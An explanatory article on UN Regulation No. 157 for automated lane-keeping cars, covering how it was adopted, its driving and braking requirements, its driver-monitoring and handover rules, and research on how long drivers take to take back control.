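# UN Regulation No. 157 on Automated Lane Keeping Systems

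## What the regulation is and how it was adopted

UN Regulation No. 157 is an international rule for approving passenger cars that can drive themselves within a motorway lane. It covers only the Automated Lane Keeping System (ALKS), which steers, brakes and accelerates for extended periods without further input once the driver switches it on. Government delegates adopted the regulation in Geneva in June 2020, and it took effect on 22 January 2021. It was the first binding international regulation for cars whose drivers may do something else until the system signals them to take over.

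The original text of UN Regulation No. 157 covered only passenger cars keeping to one lane at up to 60 km/h on a motorway with a central barrier. In a traffic jam on such a road, a driver who is belted and in the driver's seat can switch the system on, and the car follows the vehicle ahead, stopping and moving off as needed. The driver can then read the news on the dashboard screen. Near the end of the stretch where the system may work, the screen cuts out and the system prompts the driver to take the wheel. If the driver doesn't respond, the car stops automatically. Mondaq's *UN Regulation on Level 3 Lane Keeping System* sets out the conditions on the seat belt and the type of road, and TÜV Rheinland's *UN Regulation on Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS)* describes the screen and the automatic stop.

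### Assisting a driver and replacing one

Engineers usually place such systems on a scale from SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry. The scale runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, a car that can drive itself anywhere. The step that matters for Regulation No. 157 is the one from Level 2 to Level 3. A Level 2 car can steer and control its speed at the same time, but the person at the wheel supervises throughout. If a van cuts in and the car fails to react, the driver should have been watching and should have braked. At Level 3 the system does all the driving under set conditions, so noticing the van is the system's job. The person must still take over when asked. (At Level 4 nobody needs to stand ready.)

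The automation level depends on whether the driver has to watch the road. Whether the driver is holding the wheel is a poor guide, because some Level 2 cars also allow hands-free driving.

Earlier UN rules dealt with driver assistance. BASt, Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, helped adapt Regulation No. 79, on steering, to systems that steer continuously, and carmakers already sold cars with lane guidance and assisted lane changes. By contrast, the introduction to Regulation No. 157, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Proposal for a new UN regulation on uniform provisions* (2020), describes the activated system as "in primary control of the vehicle" and the regulation as a first regulatory step for automated driving in traffic. Christian Gnandt of the German testing company TÜV SÜD welcomed the chance to move "from SAE level 2 to SAE level 3 for the first time", according to Connected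 Automated Driving's *TÜV SÜD explains first SAE level 3 UNECE regulation*. His description is accurate, though TÜV SÜD sells vehicle testing and so had a commercial reason to welcome the change.

### The 1958 Agreement and type approval

The regulation draws its legal force from a 1958 treaty under the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Any UN member may join the 1958 Agreement, and its contracting parties include the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Nigeria. The agreement's aim is largely commercial, to let manufacturers meet one set of technical rules instead of a different set in each country.

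The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) administers the Agreement. WP.29 meets in March, June and November, and any UN member may take part, as the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2020) explains. Subsidiary working parties do the technical work beforehand, and GRVA is the one for automated, autonomous and connected vehicles. Informal groups of government and industry experts under GRVA write the first draft of a new regulation. The draft then goes to GRVA and on to WP.29, where a committee of all the contracting parties votes on it.

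The United Nations (2016) published the current text of the Agreement, its third revision. Most parties apply it through type approval, in which a manufacturer submits a vehicle type to the approval authority of one contracting party. The authority, or a technical service (a testing organisation) acting for it, checks the type against the regulation. The authority must also confirm that the factory can keep building vehicles that match the approved type. The manufacturer then certifies that each vehicle it sells matches that type, and the authority reviews the manufacturer's production controls at least once every three years.

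The other parties that apply the regulation must then accept the approval for their own markets "without requiring any further testing, documentation, certification or marking". If Germany approves a lane-keeping system, for example, Japan cannot insist on testing it again. This mutual recognition relies heavily on the first authority to assess the system properly. As a safeguard under the Agreement, a country that finds cars that do not comply with the regulation reports them to the authority that approved them. That authority normally has three months to get the fault corrected before it must withdraw the approval. If the fault is technical, other countries may ban the sale and use of the cars in the meantime.

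### How a draft becomes a regulation

An appendix to the Agreement, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annex to the Council Decision* (2015), sets out the voting rules. Each country has one vote, at least half of the contracting parties must take part, and a new regulation needs four-fifths of those present and voting. The threshold used to be two-thirds, according to the European Parliament's *United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) 'Revised 1958 Agreement'*. The EU's representative may cast the votes of its member states.

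After a successful vote, the UN Secretary-General notifies all the parties of the text, and they have six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation counts as adopted. It then enters into force on the date given in its text for every party except those that have given notice that they disagree with it or do not intend to apply it on that date. A party that stays out at first can join later, with a 60-day delay, and one that wants to leave must give a year's notice.

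### The drafting

The main draft came from the informal group on automatically commanded steering functions (ACSF), the UN's term for steering controlled by the car's electronics. The group, whose secretary was an expert from Germany, held its 25th session in January 2020. *UN Regulation No. 157*, a page on the vehicle-rules website GlobalAutoRegs, lists the papers from that session. France and Germany jointly drafted the test protocols. Japan proposed pass marks for the test in which another car cuts in, and the Netherlands wanted a clearer definition of a "severe failure". The European Commission submitted comments from TRL, a British transport research laboratory, and from its own Joint Research Centre. OICA, the international association of carmakers, and CLEPA, which represents European parts suppliers, offered their own text for the annex on tests. At least four versions of the draft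 regulation appeared between 10 and 24 January.

When the group brought its draft to GRVA on 10 February, parts were blank because two other informal groups were still writing them, one on validating automated driving and the other on data recording. According to extracts from the official session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ALKS* (2020), GRVA went through the draft in detail, seeking agreement on the passages in square brackets, which mark unsettled wording in UN drafts. It then had its secretary merge the three groups' papers into one document. The open points included a formula for when the car must avoid a vehicle cutting in and the list of events the recorder must store. The draft went through three revisions that week, and GRVA took the third as the basis for its next session.

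That session took place less than three weeks later, on 3 and 4 March. The secretary issued a new consolidated text after each half-day. GRVA had adopted one of these texts by the end of the session, and it sent that text, without square brackets, to WP.29 for a vote in June.

GRVA's speed left some issues unresolved. The chair regretted that time had run out for proposals from the United Kingdom and from AVERE, the European association for electric mobility, and GRVA postponed both to September. According to GlobalAutoRegs, GRVA also decided to collect data on the "competent and careful driver model", a benchmark in the text it had just approved. The experts evidently preferred to have a usable regulation in 2020 and refine it afterwards.

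### The EU's position and the June vote

Before the vote, the Council, where the member governments sit, had to decide the EU's position. The EU treaties require this when an international body makes decisions with legal effects. On 20 May 2020 the Commission proposed voting in favour. The Council opened a written procedure on 10 June, and every delegation had agreed by 16 June, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2020).

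Lane keeping was a small part of the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2020/848* (2020), which covered amendments to twenty existing UN regulations and five new ones, including rules on cyber security and software updates. The Commission argued for a vote in favour because the package would help European manufacturers compete, bring economies of scale and prevent the internal market from fragmenting. Its memorandum contains no separate argument about the safety of letting a driver look away from the road, a question the expert groups had addressed earlier.

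The EU's decision nevertheless mattered a great deal. With 43 parties present, a draft needed 35 votes if all of them voted, so any nine could block it, and the EU had 27 member states. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Regulation* records 42 votes in favour, none against and one abstention. The UN dates the regulation 24 June 2020, and UNECE announced it the next day.

The Secretary-General notified the parties on 22 July 2020. The regulation entered into force six months later, on 22 January 2021 (United Nations, 2020).

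### How many countries

Press reports gave different figures for the number of countries behind the regulation. TÜV SÜD's Gnandt said 42 states had agreed on it, which is the number of votes in favour. Highways News reported that 60 countries had "agreed to sign up", and the engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA expected it to apply to 60 countries. Mondaq put the number adopting it at more than 60. The figure of 60 is not a count of votes, and no country had to sign anything. It is probably a round number for the countries that take part in WP.29, which is open to countries that have not joined the 1958 Agreement.

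The legally relevant figure is the number of parties applying the regulation. The UN record lists 57, of which 54 (53 countries and the EU) have applied it since the first day. The Philippines, Uganda and Kyrgyzstan came later. The total may already be out of date. The Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Agreement concerning the Adoption of Harmonized Technical United Nations Regulations*, shows that Uzbekistan and Mongolia, which are missing from the UN list, have since joined the Agreement without excluding No. 157. The UN list also omits Ireland, which is not a party in its own right but applies UN regulations as an EU member.

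Comparing the two lists shows that every party to the Agreement in January 2021 is among the original 54, so none opted out, not even whichever party abstained in June.

A party gets onto the list by doing nothing, so its place there is no evidence that it wanted these cars on its roads or had prepared for them. According to the UN's note to the record, the date beside each original party reflects only that the party did not object. Australia has been on the list for No. 157 from the start, even though it declared when it joined the Agreement in 2000 that no UN regulation would bind it until it gave further notice.

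### What "binding" means

The regulation binds governments in their dealings with manufacturers. It does not require manufacturers to build an ALKS or drivers to use one. An authority that grants approvals under No. 157 must refuse approval to a system that does not meet its requirements, and a country that applies the regulation must accept approvals granted by other countries that apply it. Under the Agreement, it must also treat an approved system as meeting the relevant part of its own vehicle legislation. It may keep its national technical rules, but only as an alternative way for a system to reach the market. In the EU, UN regulations are used in the EU's own vehicle approval system, either as requirements or as alternatives to EU rules.

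National traffic law determines what the driver may do at the wheel. Approval certifies that the car can drive itself while the driver reads the news, but it does not make reading the news legal. In a country whose traffic code still requires constant attention, a driver could commit an offence by using an approved car as its makers intended. Germany addressed this early with a 2017 change to its Road Traffic Act, which lets drivers turn their attention from the road while such a system drives, provided they stay ready to take over.

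International traffic rules are covered by a separate treaty, the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, which a different UN body oversees. In September 2020, three months after the vote on No. 157, eight governments including France, Sweden and Russia sent that body a revised proposal for a new article on automated driving. UNECE's *Revised Amendment proposal to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic* (2020) gives their reason as greater legal certainty as vehicles become more automated. The new article took effect in July 2022, about a year and a half after No. 157 came into force.

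### The United States, Canada and China

The United States, Canada and China are not parties to the 1958 Agreement, so an approval under No. 157 has no automatic effect in any of them. All three could join. Part of the obstacle for the United States and Canada is that they rely on self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that its cars comply and the government checks afterwards. China runs its own certification scheme.

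Canada and China are outside the treaty, but both commented on the draft regulation in early 2020. The United States is also outside it but takes part in WP.29, with a delegation led by its National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes. It does so as a party to a second treaty, the 1998 Agreement, to which Canada and China also belong. Under that agreement, the parties adopt global technical regulations by consensus and then turn them into domestic rules themselves. The preamble recognises the right of national and regional authorities to keep stricter requirements (United Nations, 1998), and the parties do not have to accept one another's approvals.

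## How the car must drive and how this is checked

UN Regulation No. 157 places one broad duty on an activated system and then sets measurable rules for common situations in slow motorway traffic. The broad duty is that the system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". It must also avoid a collision when it can do so safely without causing another one, and obey the traffic rules of the country it is driving in. On the approval form, the manufacturer declares for which of the listed contracting parties an assessment has shown that the system complies with local traffic rules.

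Two versions of the text contain the 60 km/h limit. The first is the original, which the EU published in March 2021, in Spanish in the Diario Oficial de la Unión Europea (2021). The second is the United Nations text of January 2022, which includes a supplement that took effect on 30 September 2021. The supplement changed some of the checks but left the pedestrian rule, the braking threshold, the following distances and the figures for the human benchmark unchanged.

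### Switching the system on

The system is off whenever the driver starts the car, and it becomes active only if the driver deliberately switches it on. The driver must be wearing a seat belt, the car must be on a divided motorway, and cabin sensors must detect that the driver is available to take over. The weather and the road must be within the system's limits, and the data recorder must be working. The system must have no fault that affects its safe operation, and it must pass a self-check, which includes confirming that the sensors have detected at least one object at or beyond their declared range since the car started. If any of these conditions is no longer met while the system is driving, it must immediately issue a transition demand, unless the regulation provides otherwise.

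### Keeping the lane and the distance

The front tyres must not cross the outer edge of the lane marking. The system must also hold a steady position in the lane to avoid confusing other drivers, and adjust its speed or position if necessary when a vehicle is alongside.

The minimum distance to the vehicle ahead is the car's speed multiplied by a time gap, which grows with speed. The time gap is 1.0 s at 7.2 km/h, 1.3 s at 30 km/h and 1.6 s at 60 km/h, which gives distances of 2 m, 10.8 m and 26.7 m. If another car cuts in, the system restores the distance at the next opportunity, braking harshly only in an emergency. The 2022 amendments, set out in the United Nations text of March 2023, kept these figures for cars and set longer distances for buses and heavier goods vehicles, such as 40 m at 60 km/h.

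The system must also avoid hitting a lead vehicle that brakes as hard as it can, unless that vehicle has just cut in and shortened the gap. A car braking at 1 g (9.8 m/s²) stops from 60 km/h in about 14 m. Adding the 26.7 m gap gives the car behind about 41 m to stop.

### Stopping for obstacles and pedestrians

The system must be able to stop the car before reaching a stationary vehicle, a stationary person or a blocked lane, from any speed at which it is allowed to operate. The regulation requires a forward detection range of at least 46 m so that the system can detect the obstacle early enough to stop.

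The braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. At 60 km/h (16.7 m/s) and a deceleration of 5 m/s², it is 27.8 m. The car covers the remaining 18.2 m of the 46 m minimum detection range in about 1.1 s, and the system has to recognise the obstacle and apply the brakes in that time. A car with the minimum range can therefore stop for a stalled vehicle on a dry road without an emergency manoeuvre, which under the regulation is any braking demand above 5 m/s².

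When fog or heavy rain shortens the detection range, the system must compensate, for example by slowing down or handing control back to the driver. With a range of 25 m and the same reaction time and braking, the car could stop within that range from a speed of up to about 40 km/h.

Pedestrians are banned from these roads, but people do get out of broken-down cars. The system must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h, if the predicted point of impact is within 0.2 m of the car's centreline. At 5 km/h a person takes about 1.3 s to walk from the edge of a 3.5 m lane to its middle, and a car at 60 km/h covers 21 m in that time. The car needs 18 m to stop under hard braking at 7.6 m/s², so the system has to react almost as soon as the person enters the lane, or earlier. The sensors must also cover the full width of the lanes on either side, which helps the system react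 early enough.

### The emergency manoeuvre

A collision risk counts as imminent when braking at less than 5 m/s² would not prevent the collision. The system must then carry out an emergency manoeuvre, braking as hard as necessary. It may also swerve, but under the original text the car must stay inside its lane markings, so the system must rely mainly on braking.

The emergency manoeuvre continues until the danger has passed or the driver switches the system off. The system may delay switching off while the danger lasts. Once the danger has passed, the system carries on driving. If the manoeuvre brings the car to a halt, the hazard lights come on, and they go off again if the car moves away by itself.

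### When another car cuts in

A car that moves into the gap ahead is a harder case, because even a perfect system cannot avoid every such collision. The regulation therefore sets a limit based on time to collision (TTC), the gap between the two cars divided by the speed at which it is closing. The limit applies at the moment when the intruder's nearest front tyre is 0.3 m past the lane marking. The system must avoid the collision if

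TTC > v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v_rel is the difference in speed between the two cars.

The formula follows from the braking distance. To avoid a collision, the car only has to slow to the intruder's speed. Braking at 6 m/s², it gets v_rel²/(2 × 6) metres closer to the intruder before their speeds match. Dividing that distance by v_rel gives the first term of the formula, which is a time. The 0.35 s allows for the delay before the brakes take effect, when the gap is still closing at the full rate.

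Take a car at 60 km/h and an intruder at 40 km/h. The difference is 5.56 m/s, so the limit is 0.46 s + 0.35 s = 0.81 s, which corresponds to a gap of about 4.5 m. If the gap is any larger, the system must avoid the collision. The limit rises quickly as the intruder gets slower:

| Intruder's speed (car at 60 km/h) | TTC limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 0.58 s | 1.6 m |
| 40 km/h | 0.81 s | 4.5 m |
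| 30 km/h | 1.04 s | 8.7 m |
| 20 km/h | 1.28 s | 14.2 m |

For the rule to apply, the intruder's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 s before its tyre reached the 0.3 m line, and the intruder must hold a constant speed lower than the car's. Adding the 0.35 s allowance gives the system at least 1.07 s from the first visible movement until it must be braking at 6 m/s², about the same as the reaction time for a stationary obstacle.

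The second condition excludes from the formula a common kind of bad driving, in which someone cuts in and then brakes. The broad duty and the comparison with a human driver apply to that case instead. Even when a collision falls outside the formula, the system must not switch itself off or unreasonably change its control strategy.

### The "competent and careful human driver"

For situations without a specific rule, the system must reduce risk at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could. An annex models this driver in a simulation as someone who can only brake. The simulation covers three situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead brakes suddenly, or the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle.

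In a cut-in, the simulated driver starts to judge the risk once the other car's centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane, since cars normally wander by up to that much. Judging the risk takes 0.4 s, and braking starts 0.75 s later. Deceleration then builds over 0.6 s to 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s². The first three figures come from Japanese data, and the last from experiments by Japan and the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration.

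The simulation runs this driver through many combinations of speed, distance and sideways movement. Collisions the driver avoids count as preventable, and an ALKS is expected to avoid them too. The rest count as unpreventable, although under the annex an ALKS is expected to avoid some of those as well.

From 60 km/h, a driver with these reactions travels about 19 m before braking starts and 23 m while braking, or 42 m in all. That is within the 46 m detection range but slightly more than the 41 m available behind a lead car that brakes at 1 g, so at the minimum following distance the simulated driver would hit the car in front. In the annex's own simulation, the driver avoids this collision only by following 2.0 s behind instead of 1.6 s. The regulation allows the system to follow at 1.6 s but still requires it to stop in time.

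The cut-in formula is also stricter than the benchmark. Suppose the intruder at 40 km/h has been visibly moving sideways for only 0.72 s when its tyre reaches the 0.3 m line. Even if the simulated driver starts judging the risk at the first visible movement, they need a gap of about 6 m at that line to avoid a collision, while the formula requires the system to avoid one with a gap of 4.5 m.

The benchmark is weaker on care. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey, interprets "careful" as being aware of risk in good time and "competent" as driving well in critical situations. The simulated driver is competent in that sense because it reacts quickly and brakes hard. But the annex treats a cut-in as dangerous only when the TTC is below 2 s, a value chosen from UN guidelines on warning signals. If the gap is closing at 40 km/h, a driver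 who waits until that point has 22 m in which to lose the speed difference but needs about 24 m. The model would class the collision as unpreventable, though a driver who had eased off a second earlier could have avoided it easily. The survey also warns that an overly careful reference driver would make automated cars too timid to be useful.

*Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (Reddy, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) criticises virtual testing more broadly, arguing that it concentrates on avoiding collisions and lacks a comprehensive way to judge driving behaviour. The paper proposes a framework for assessing careful and competent driving both in individual scenarios and in aggregate, including after cars have gone on sale. The criticism applies well to this benchmark, because a system could match the simulated driver in every scenario and still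 habitually brake late and hard, which a careful motorist would avoid.

The benchmark has limited legal weight. Under the original text, manufacturers had to demonstrate their system's performance by "taking guidance" from the annex, and under the 2021 supplement the model only "may be taken as guidance". The 2022 amendments went some way towards requiring more care by adding a duty to act in anticipation before a situation becomes critical, for example with pedestrians or cars cutting in. That duty has no numerical threshold, so its effect depends on the people who assess the car.

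### Auditing the safety case

Track tests can cover only a small share of what happens on a motorway, so approval also depends on an audit of the manufacturer's argument that the system is safe. The manufacturer must describe how the system works and where it can operate, analyse what could go wrong, and declare that the system is free from unreasonable risks. It must also show that it has working procedures for managing safety from design until the cars go out of use, including procedures for monitoring collisions that the system causes and reporting critical incidents to the approval authorities.

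The approval authority or its technical service spot-checks selected hazards to see whether the manufacturer's reasoning is sound and whether it has built what it described. It must simulate a fault in at least one electronic unit and observe the reaction, but the regulation rules out testing several simultaneous failures. The manufacturer keeps the most sensitive analysis but must make it available for inspection. The assessors must be competent in two international standards, one on failures of electronic systems and the other on hazards that arise without a failure, such as a sensor missing an object.

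The audit uses two different standards of comparison. The annex defines an unreasonable risk as one higher than that of a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle", but the manufacturer's validation results need only show that the system does not increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. The second standard is easier to meet because manually driven vehicles include those with tired or drunk drivers. An assessor could reasonably insist on the first, but it is unclear from the text which prevails.

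Other countries have to accept the result, but the 2021 supplement reduced the information they receive about it. The original text, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, required the information for other approval authorities to include the results of the verification tests. The supplement removed that requirement but kept the description of the system on the approval form.

### Track and road tests

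The technical service carries out or witnesses a minimum set of physical tests. The regulation sets few exact values, so the technical service chooses the speeds, distances and angles, and records them so that others can repeat the tests. Leaving this choice to the technical service makes it harder for a manufacturer to tune a car to a known test, but two services may set tests of different difficulty.

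The lane-keeping test lasts at least five minutes, with a lead vehicle that swerves within the lane and another vehicle driving close alongside. In the obstacle tests, the car faces a stationary car, motorcycle and pedestrian, a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h, a partly blocked lane, several obstacles in a row, and an obstacle on a bend. In the vehicle-following test, the lead vehicle brakes to a standstill at 6 m/s² or more. Modern cars can brake much harder than that minimum, and the rule itself covers full braking.

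The technical service tests cut-ins at different gaps and speeds. It includes some in which it expects a collision, to check that the system still acts to reduce the harm. In another test, the lead vehicle swerves away at the last moment and reveals a stationary obstacle. To check the sensors, the technical service places a motorcycle and a pedestrian at the far edges of the neighbouring lanes.

The technical service also assesses the car in real traffic, on a route and at a time it chooses. It checks, among other things, that the system obeys traffic rules and does not switch on outside its limits. It assesses how the system handles roadworks, tunnels, faded lane markings, emergency vehicles and police directing traffic only if it considers this justified, and under the supplement it can do so through simulation or documents alone. These are some of the situations an automated car is most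 likely to handle badly, so leaving them to the tester's discretion is a weakness. The supplement does add a safeguard by stating that simulation cannot replace the required physical tests.

### The data recorder

Every car with an ALKS must carry a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), mainly to show whether the driver or the ALKS was in control. The DSSAD logs each time the ALKS switches on or off, and how the driver switched it off. It also logs transition demands and their causes, emergency and minimum risk manoeuvres, serious failures and detected collisions. Each entry has a date, a time and a way to identify the software version.

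The required data include no speed, position or camera images, so they can show that the system was driving but not whether it drove well. The recorded times need only be accurate to within one second, in which a car at 60 km/h travels almost 17 m. The recorder must preserve the order of events that share the same time. An investigator could therefore tell whether a driver took the wheel before or after an emergency manoeuvre began, but perhaps not how long before or after.

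The data must survive crashes as severe as those in the UN's standard impact tests, and the recorder must be protected against tampering. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest. The regulation sets no minimum capacity, although a footnote mentions a proposal for 2,500 entries, roughly six months of use. Who may read the data depends on national law.

Under the 2022 amendments, if a car has both a DSSAD and a separate event data recorder for crashes, investigators must be able to retrieve the DSSAD entries from at least the last 30 seconds before a crash together with the recorder's crash data.

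## How the car watches the driver and hands back control

UN Regulation No. 157 requires sensors that check the driver while the system is on, and it sets a procedure for handing back control. The details below come from the United Nations text of January 2022. The 2022 amendments, in the text of March 2023, did not change the time limits.

### Present, available and attentive

The system must issue a transition demand if the driver is out of the seat for more than one second or unbuckles the seat belt.

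A person can sit belted in the driver's seat and still be asleep, so the system must also detect whether the driver is available. It needs at least two signs of availability, each confirmed within the last 30 seconds. The regulation's examples are blinking, eye closure, a conscious movement of the head or body, and the use of a control reserved for the driver. With fewer than two signs, the system must immediately give a distinctive warning. If the driver responds, the system keeps driving. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the system must issue a transition demand. The system must follow the same steps when its sensors can no longer monitor two signs, perhaps because sunglasses hide the driver's eyes.

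The manufacturer chooses the signs and must justify the choice to the technical service with documented evidence. *L3 ALKS* (Seymour, 2022) reports that Audi's development cars used a camera in the upper part of the instrument panel to track blinking and head position and movement. The 30 seconds are an upper limit, so a system may treat the driver as unavailable sooner.

A driver can be available without being attentive. One who is reading email on the dashboard screen, for example, counts as available because they blink and shift about. A driver counts as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the rear-view mirrors, or moving their head mainly towards the driving task. The manufacturer may use other criteria that are equally safe. Attentiveness helps determine how firmly the driver must turn the wheel to override the system, and whether taking hold of the wheel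 after a transition demand counts as taking over.

### Why the screen goes blank

Films, email and anything else unrelated to driving must disappear from the car's own displays as soon as the system issues a transition demand or switches off. This removes the most likely distraction just when the driver needs to look up.

The rule cannot apply to a book or a phone in the driver's hand. *General Safety Regulation* (Huysamen, Collins and Wardle, 2021), a study by the research laboratory TRL for the European Commission, found that drivers holding such items are slower to take the wheel, partly because they must put the item down first.

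### The transition demand

When the system must issue a transition demand depends on the cause. For a planned event, such as reaching the exit where the driver will leave the motorway, it must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before the exit even if the driver never responds. At 60 km/h, that means at least 200 m before the exit, since the car covers 167 m in the minimum waiting time of 10 seconds and another 35 m while braking. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks, missing lane markings or a load falling from a truck, the system must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem. It must also do so immediately for a failure that affects its operation.

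The demand starts with a visual signal plus a sound, a vibration or both. The display must include a picture of hands and a steering wheel. Within 4 seconds, the system must escalate the demand and, unless the car is standing still, add a warning the driver can feel, such as a vibrating seat or a brief jerk of the brakes.

Meanwhile, the system keeps driving. It may slow down, but it should not stop the car unless the traffic requires it or a braking jerk that starts below 20 km/h brings the car to a halt. For at least 10 seconds, the car still steers, keeps its distance and brakes for obstacles, which is the main difference from a driver assistance system that switches off when it loses the lane markings. After a severe failure, however, the system may no longer be able to meet the regulation's requirements and may start the minimum risk manoeuvre at once.

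The driver can take over by gripping the wheel while paying attention, steering against the system, braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel, or using the off switch. The switch must be protected against accidental presses. Pressing a pedal with no hand on the wheel triggers a transition demand but does not switch the system off. The British Department for Transport's call for evidence, *Safe Use of Automated Lane Keeping System (ALKS)* (2020), gives the brake pedal as an example of why drivers will need instruction.

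Once the ALKS is off, the car must not switch automatically to a Level 2 system that continues to steer or control speed. This presumably prevents drivers from thinking they have taken over when the car is still doing part of the driving. Emergency braking and stability control stay on, and the car is allowed to provide some steering support that fades as the driver gets used to the wheel.

### The minimum risk manoeuvre

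If the driver does not respond, the system must wait at least 10 seconds after the demand began before starting the minimum risk manoeuvre. It then switches on the hazard lights and slows the car, aiming for a deceleration of no more than 4 m/s², which is firm braking but well short of an emergency stop. The driver can still take over at any point before the car stops.

Under the original text, the car stops in its own lane. If the lane markings are not visible, it follows a path that suits the traffic and the road. After the stop, the system switches off, the hazard lights stay on, and the car cannot move until somebody drives it. The driver cannot use the system again until they restart the car.

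Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot was the first system approved under the regulation. If the driver still fails to respond after the car has stopped, Drive Pilot places an emergency call and unlocks the doors, Seymour reports. Mercedes-Benz added the emergency call, which the regulation does not require.

### A driver who falls asleep

Suppose a car is travelling at a steady 60 km/h (16.7 m/s) and the driver falls asleep just after giving the last signs of availability. The system takes the full time allowed for each monitoring step and starts the minimum risk manoeuvre as early as permitted.

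| Time since falling asleep | Event | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 30 s | The availability signs expire and the warning starts | 500 m |
| 45 s | The transition demand starts | 750 m |
| 49 s | Latest time for the vibration or braking jerk | 817 m |
| 55 s | The minimum risk manoeuvre starts | 917 m |
| 59 s | The car stops | 951 m |

Braking from 60 km/h at 4 m/s² takes 4.2 seconds and 35 m, so the car stops after about 59 seconds and 950 m. A good system would stop sooner, because a camera can notice closed eyes within a few seconds. The stop can also legally take longer, because the 10 seconds are a minimum and a manufacturer may wait longer or brake more gently.

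The system is still driving during this minute. The danger is that something else goes wrong, or that the transition demand wakes the driver and they take the wheel before they are fit to drive.

### Evidence on the 10 seconds

Ten seconds is ample time for an average driver to take back control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles on handovers, cites an earlier analysis of 520 takeover cases. In that analysis, mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies and averaged 2.72 seconds.

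These figures are somewhat too favourable to the regulation. Liang and colleagues measure the time from the request to the driver's first conscious input, such as pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. In the simulator study *Highly automated driving*, drivers had 8 seconds to press a pedal, turn the wheel or push a button after a request that might come while they were reading. Regulation No. 157 requires more than a pedal press, so a handover that satisfies it may take longer. In addition, most experiments use simulators, and times measured in real cars can differ substantially.

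A bigger problem is that averages don show how long slow drivers take. Many drivers take over quickly, but some take much longer. Huysamen and colleagues therefore looked for the time within which 95% of drivers had responded. Only seven of the studies they reviewed reported it, and in four of those it was more than 10 seconds. Some of the slow results reflect how the experiments were designed. One study used only a visual alert, which the regulation does not allow, and another gave drivers up to 30 seconds. The evidence is more worrying for people who were reading. The TRL team proposed a minimum of 10 seconds when the driver's hands are free and 15 seconds when the driver is holding something. A car at 60 km/h travels 83 m in the extra 5 seconds.

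Drivers also take the wheel sooner than they work out what is happening on the road. In one experiment described by Huysamen and colleagues, drivers who had been reading took an average of 7.0 seconds to look at the mirrors and 9.3 seconds to look at the speedometer. Drivers who had been playing a game took 7.8 and 10.4 seconds. Another study recorded delays of up to 15 seconds. Under Regulation No. 157, a driver who holds the wheel and looks at the road ahead has taken over, even if they have not checked the mirrors.

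For this reason, the TRL team wanted the system to keep supporting drivers after the handover until they had full, stable control. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety centre funded by insurers, agreed. Other stakeholders replied that ordinary driver assistance would be enough. TRL's experts disagreed, pointing out that an emergency lane-keeping system built to the minimum standard gives only a warning when a car drifts over a dashed line, and most lines between motorway lanes are dashed. The regulation allows steering support that fades out gradually, but does not require it.

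Raising the minimum for everyone would also have drawbacks. Liang and colleagues found that outcomes improve when drivers have more time than they need, but get worse when the period is unnecessarily long. Drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Their review suggests predicting how long a particular driver will need and adding a margin. Regulation No. 157 allows this for periods longer than its 10-second minimum, but a driver predicted to need only 4 seconds would still have to be given 10.

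Such predictions are still experimental. Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, recorded drivers' pupils and eye movements in a simulator during the 5 seconds before a takeover, then compared machine-learning models that used such measures to predict reaction time. They analyzed 108 valid trials from 27 of the 42 participants, which is a small sample for setting a safety limit.

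### Drowsy drivers

The availability test detects sleep better than drowsiness, because a drowsy person still blinks and moves. If the warning rouses them, they only have to show two signs of availability for the system to continue without a transition demand. In principle, this could happen repeatedly on the same journey.

Automation makes drowsiness more likely, because drivers with little to do become tired. Huysamen and colleagues found some evidence that reading or watching something helps drivers stay alert, which is a reason to allow these activities even though they slow the takeover. But a camera has to see the driver's eyes to measure drowsiness continuously, and it may not see them when the driver looks down at a book. For these and other reasons, the TRL team concluded in 2021 that it was not yet feasible to write a full regulation for driver availability monitoring at Levels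 3 and 4. By then, Regulation No. 157 was already in force with a much looser test.

*The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on sleeping drivers. The researchers told 24 people to sleep no more than four hours the night before, then let them nap in a driving simulator for 20, 40 or 60 minutes. The car woke them with a request to take over within 30 seconds. Compared with people who were already awake, drivers made more errors after waking from the deeper stages of sleep, while takeover times rose most clearly after the lightest stage. Heart rates also rose, which the researchers suspect was due to stress, even though brain activity still showed signs of sleep. They advise against waking people from deeper sleep to drive, and recommend giving anyone woken this way enough time to recover first.

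The experiment was harsher than an ALKS journey in some ways, since the participants were short of sleep and in reclined seats. In the worked example above, the driver has been asleep for 45 seconds when the transition demand begins and is probably still in light sleep. That makes deep-sleep errors less likely, but Tomzig and colleagues found the clearest delays after light sleep. The ALKS driver may also have only 10 seconds instead of 30.

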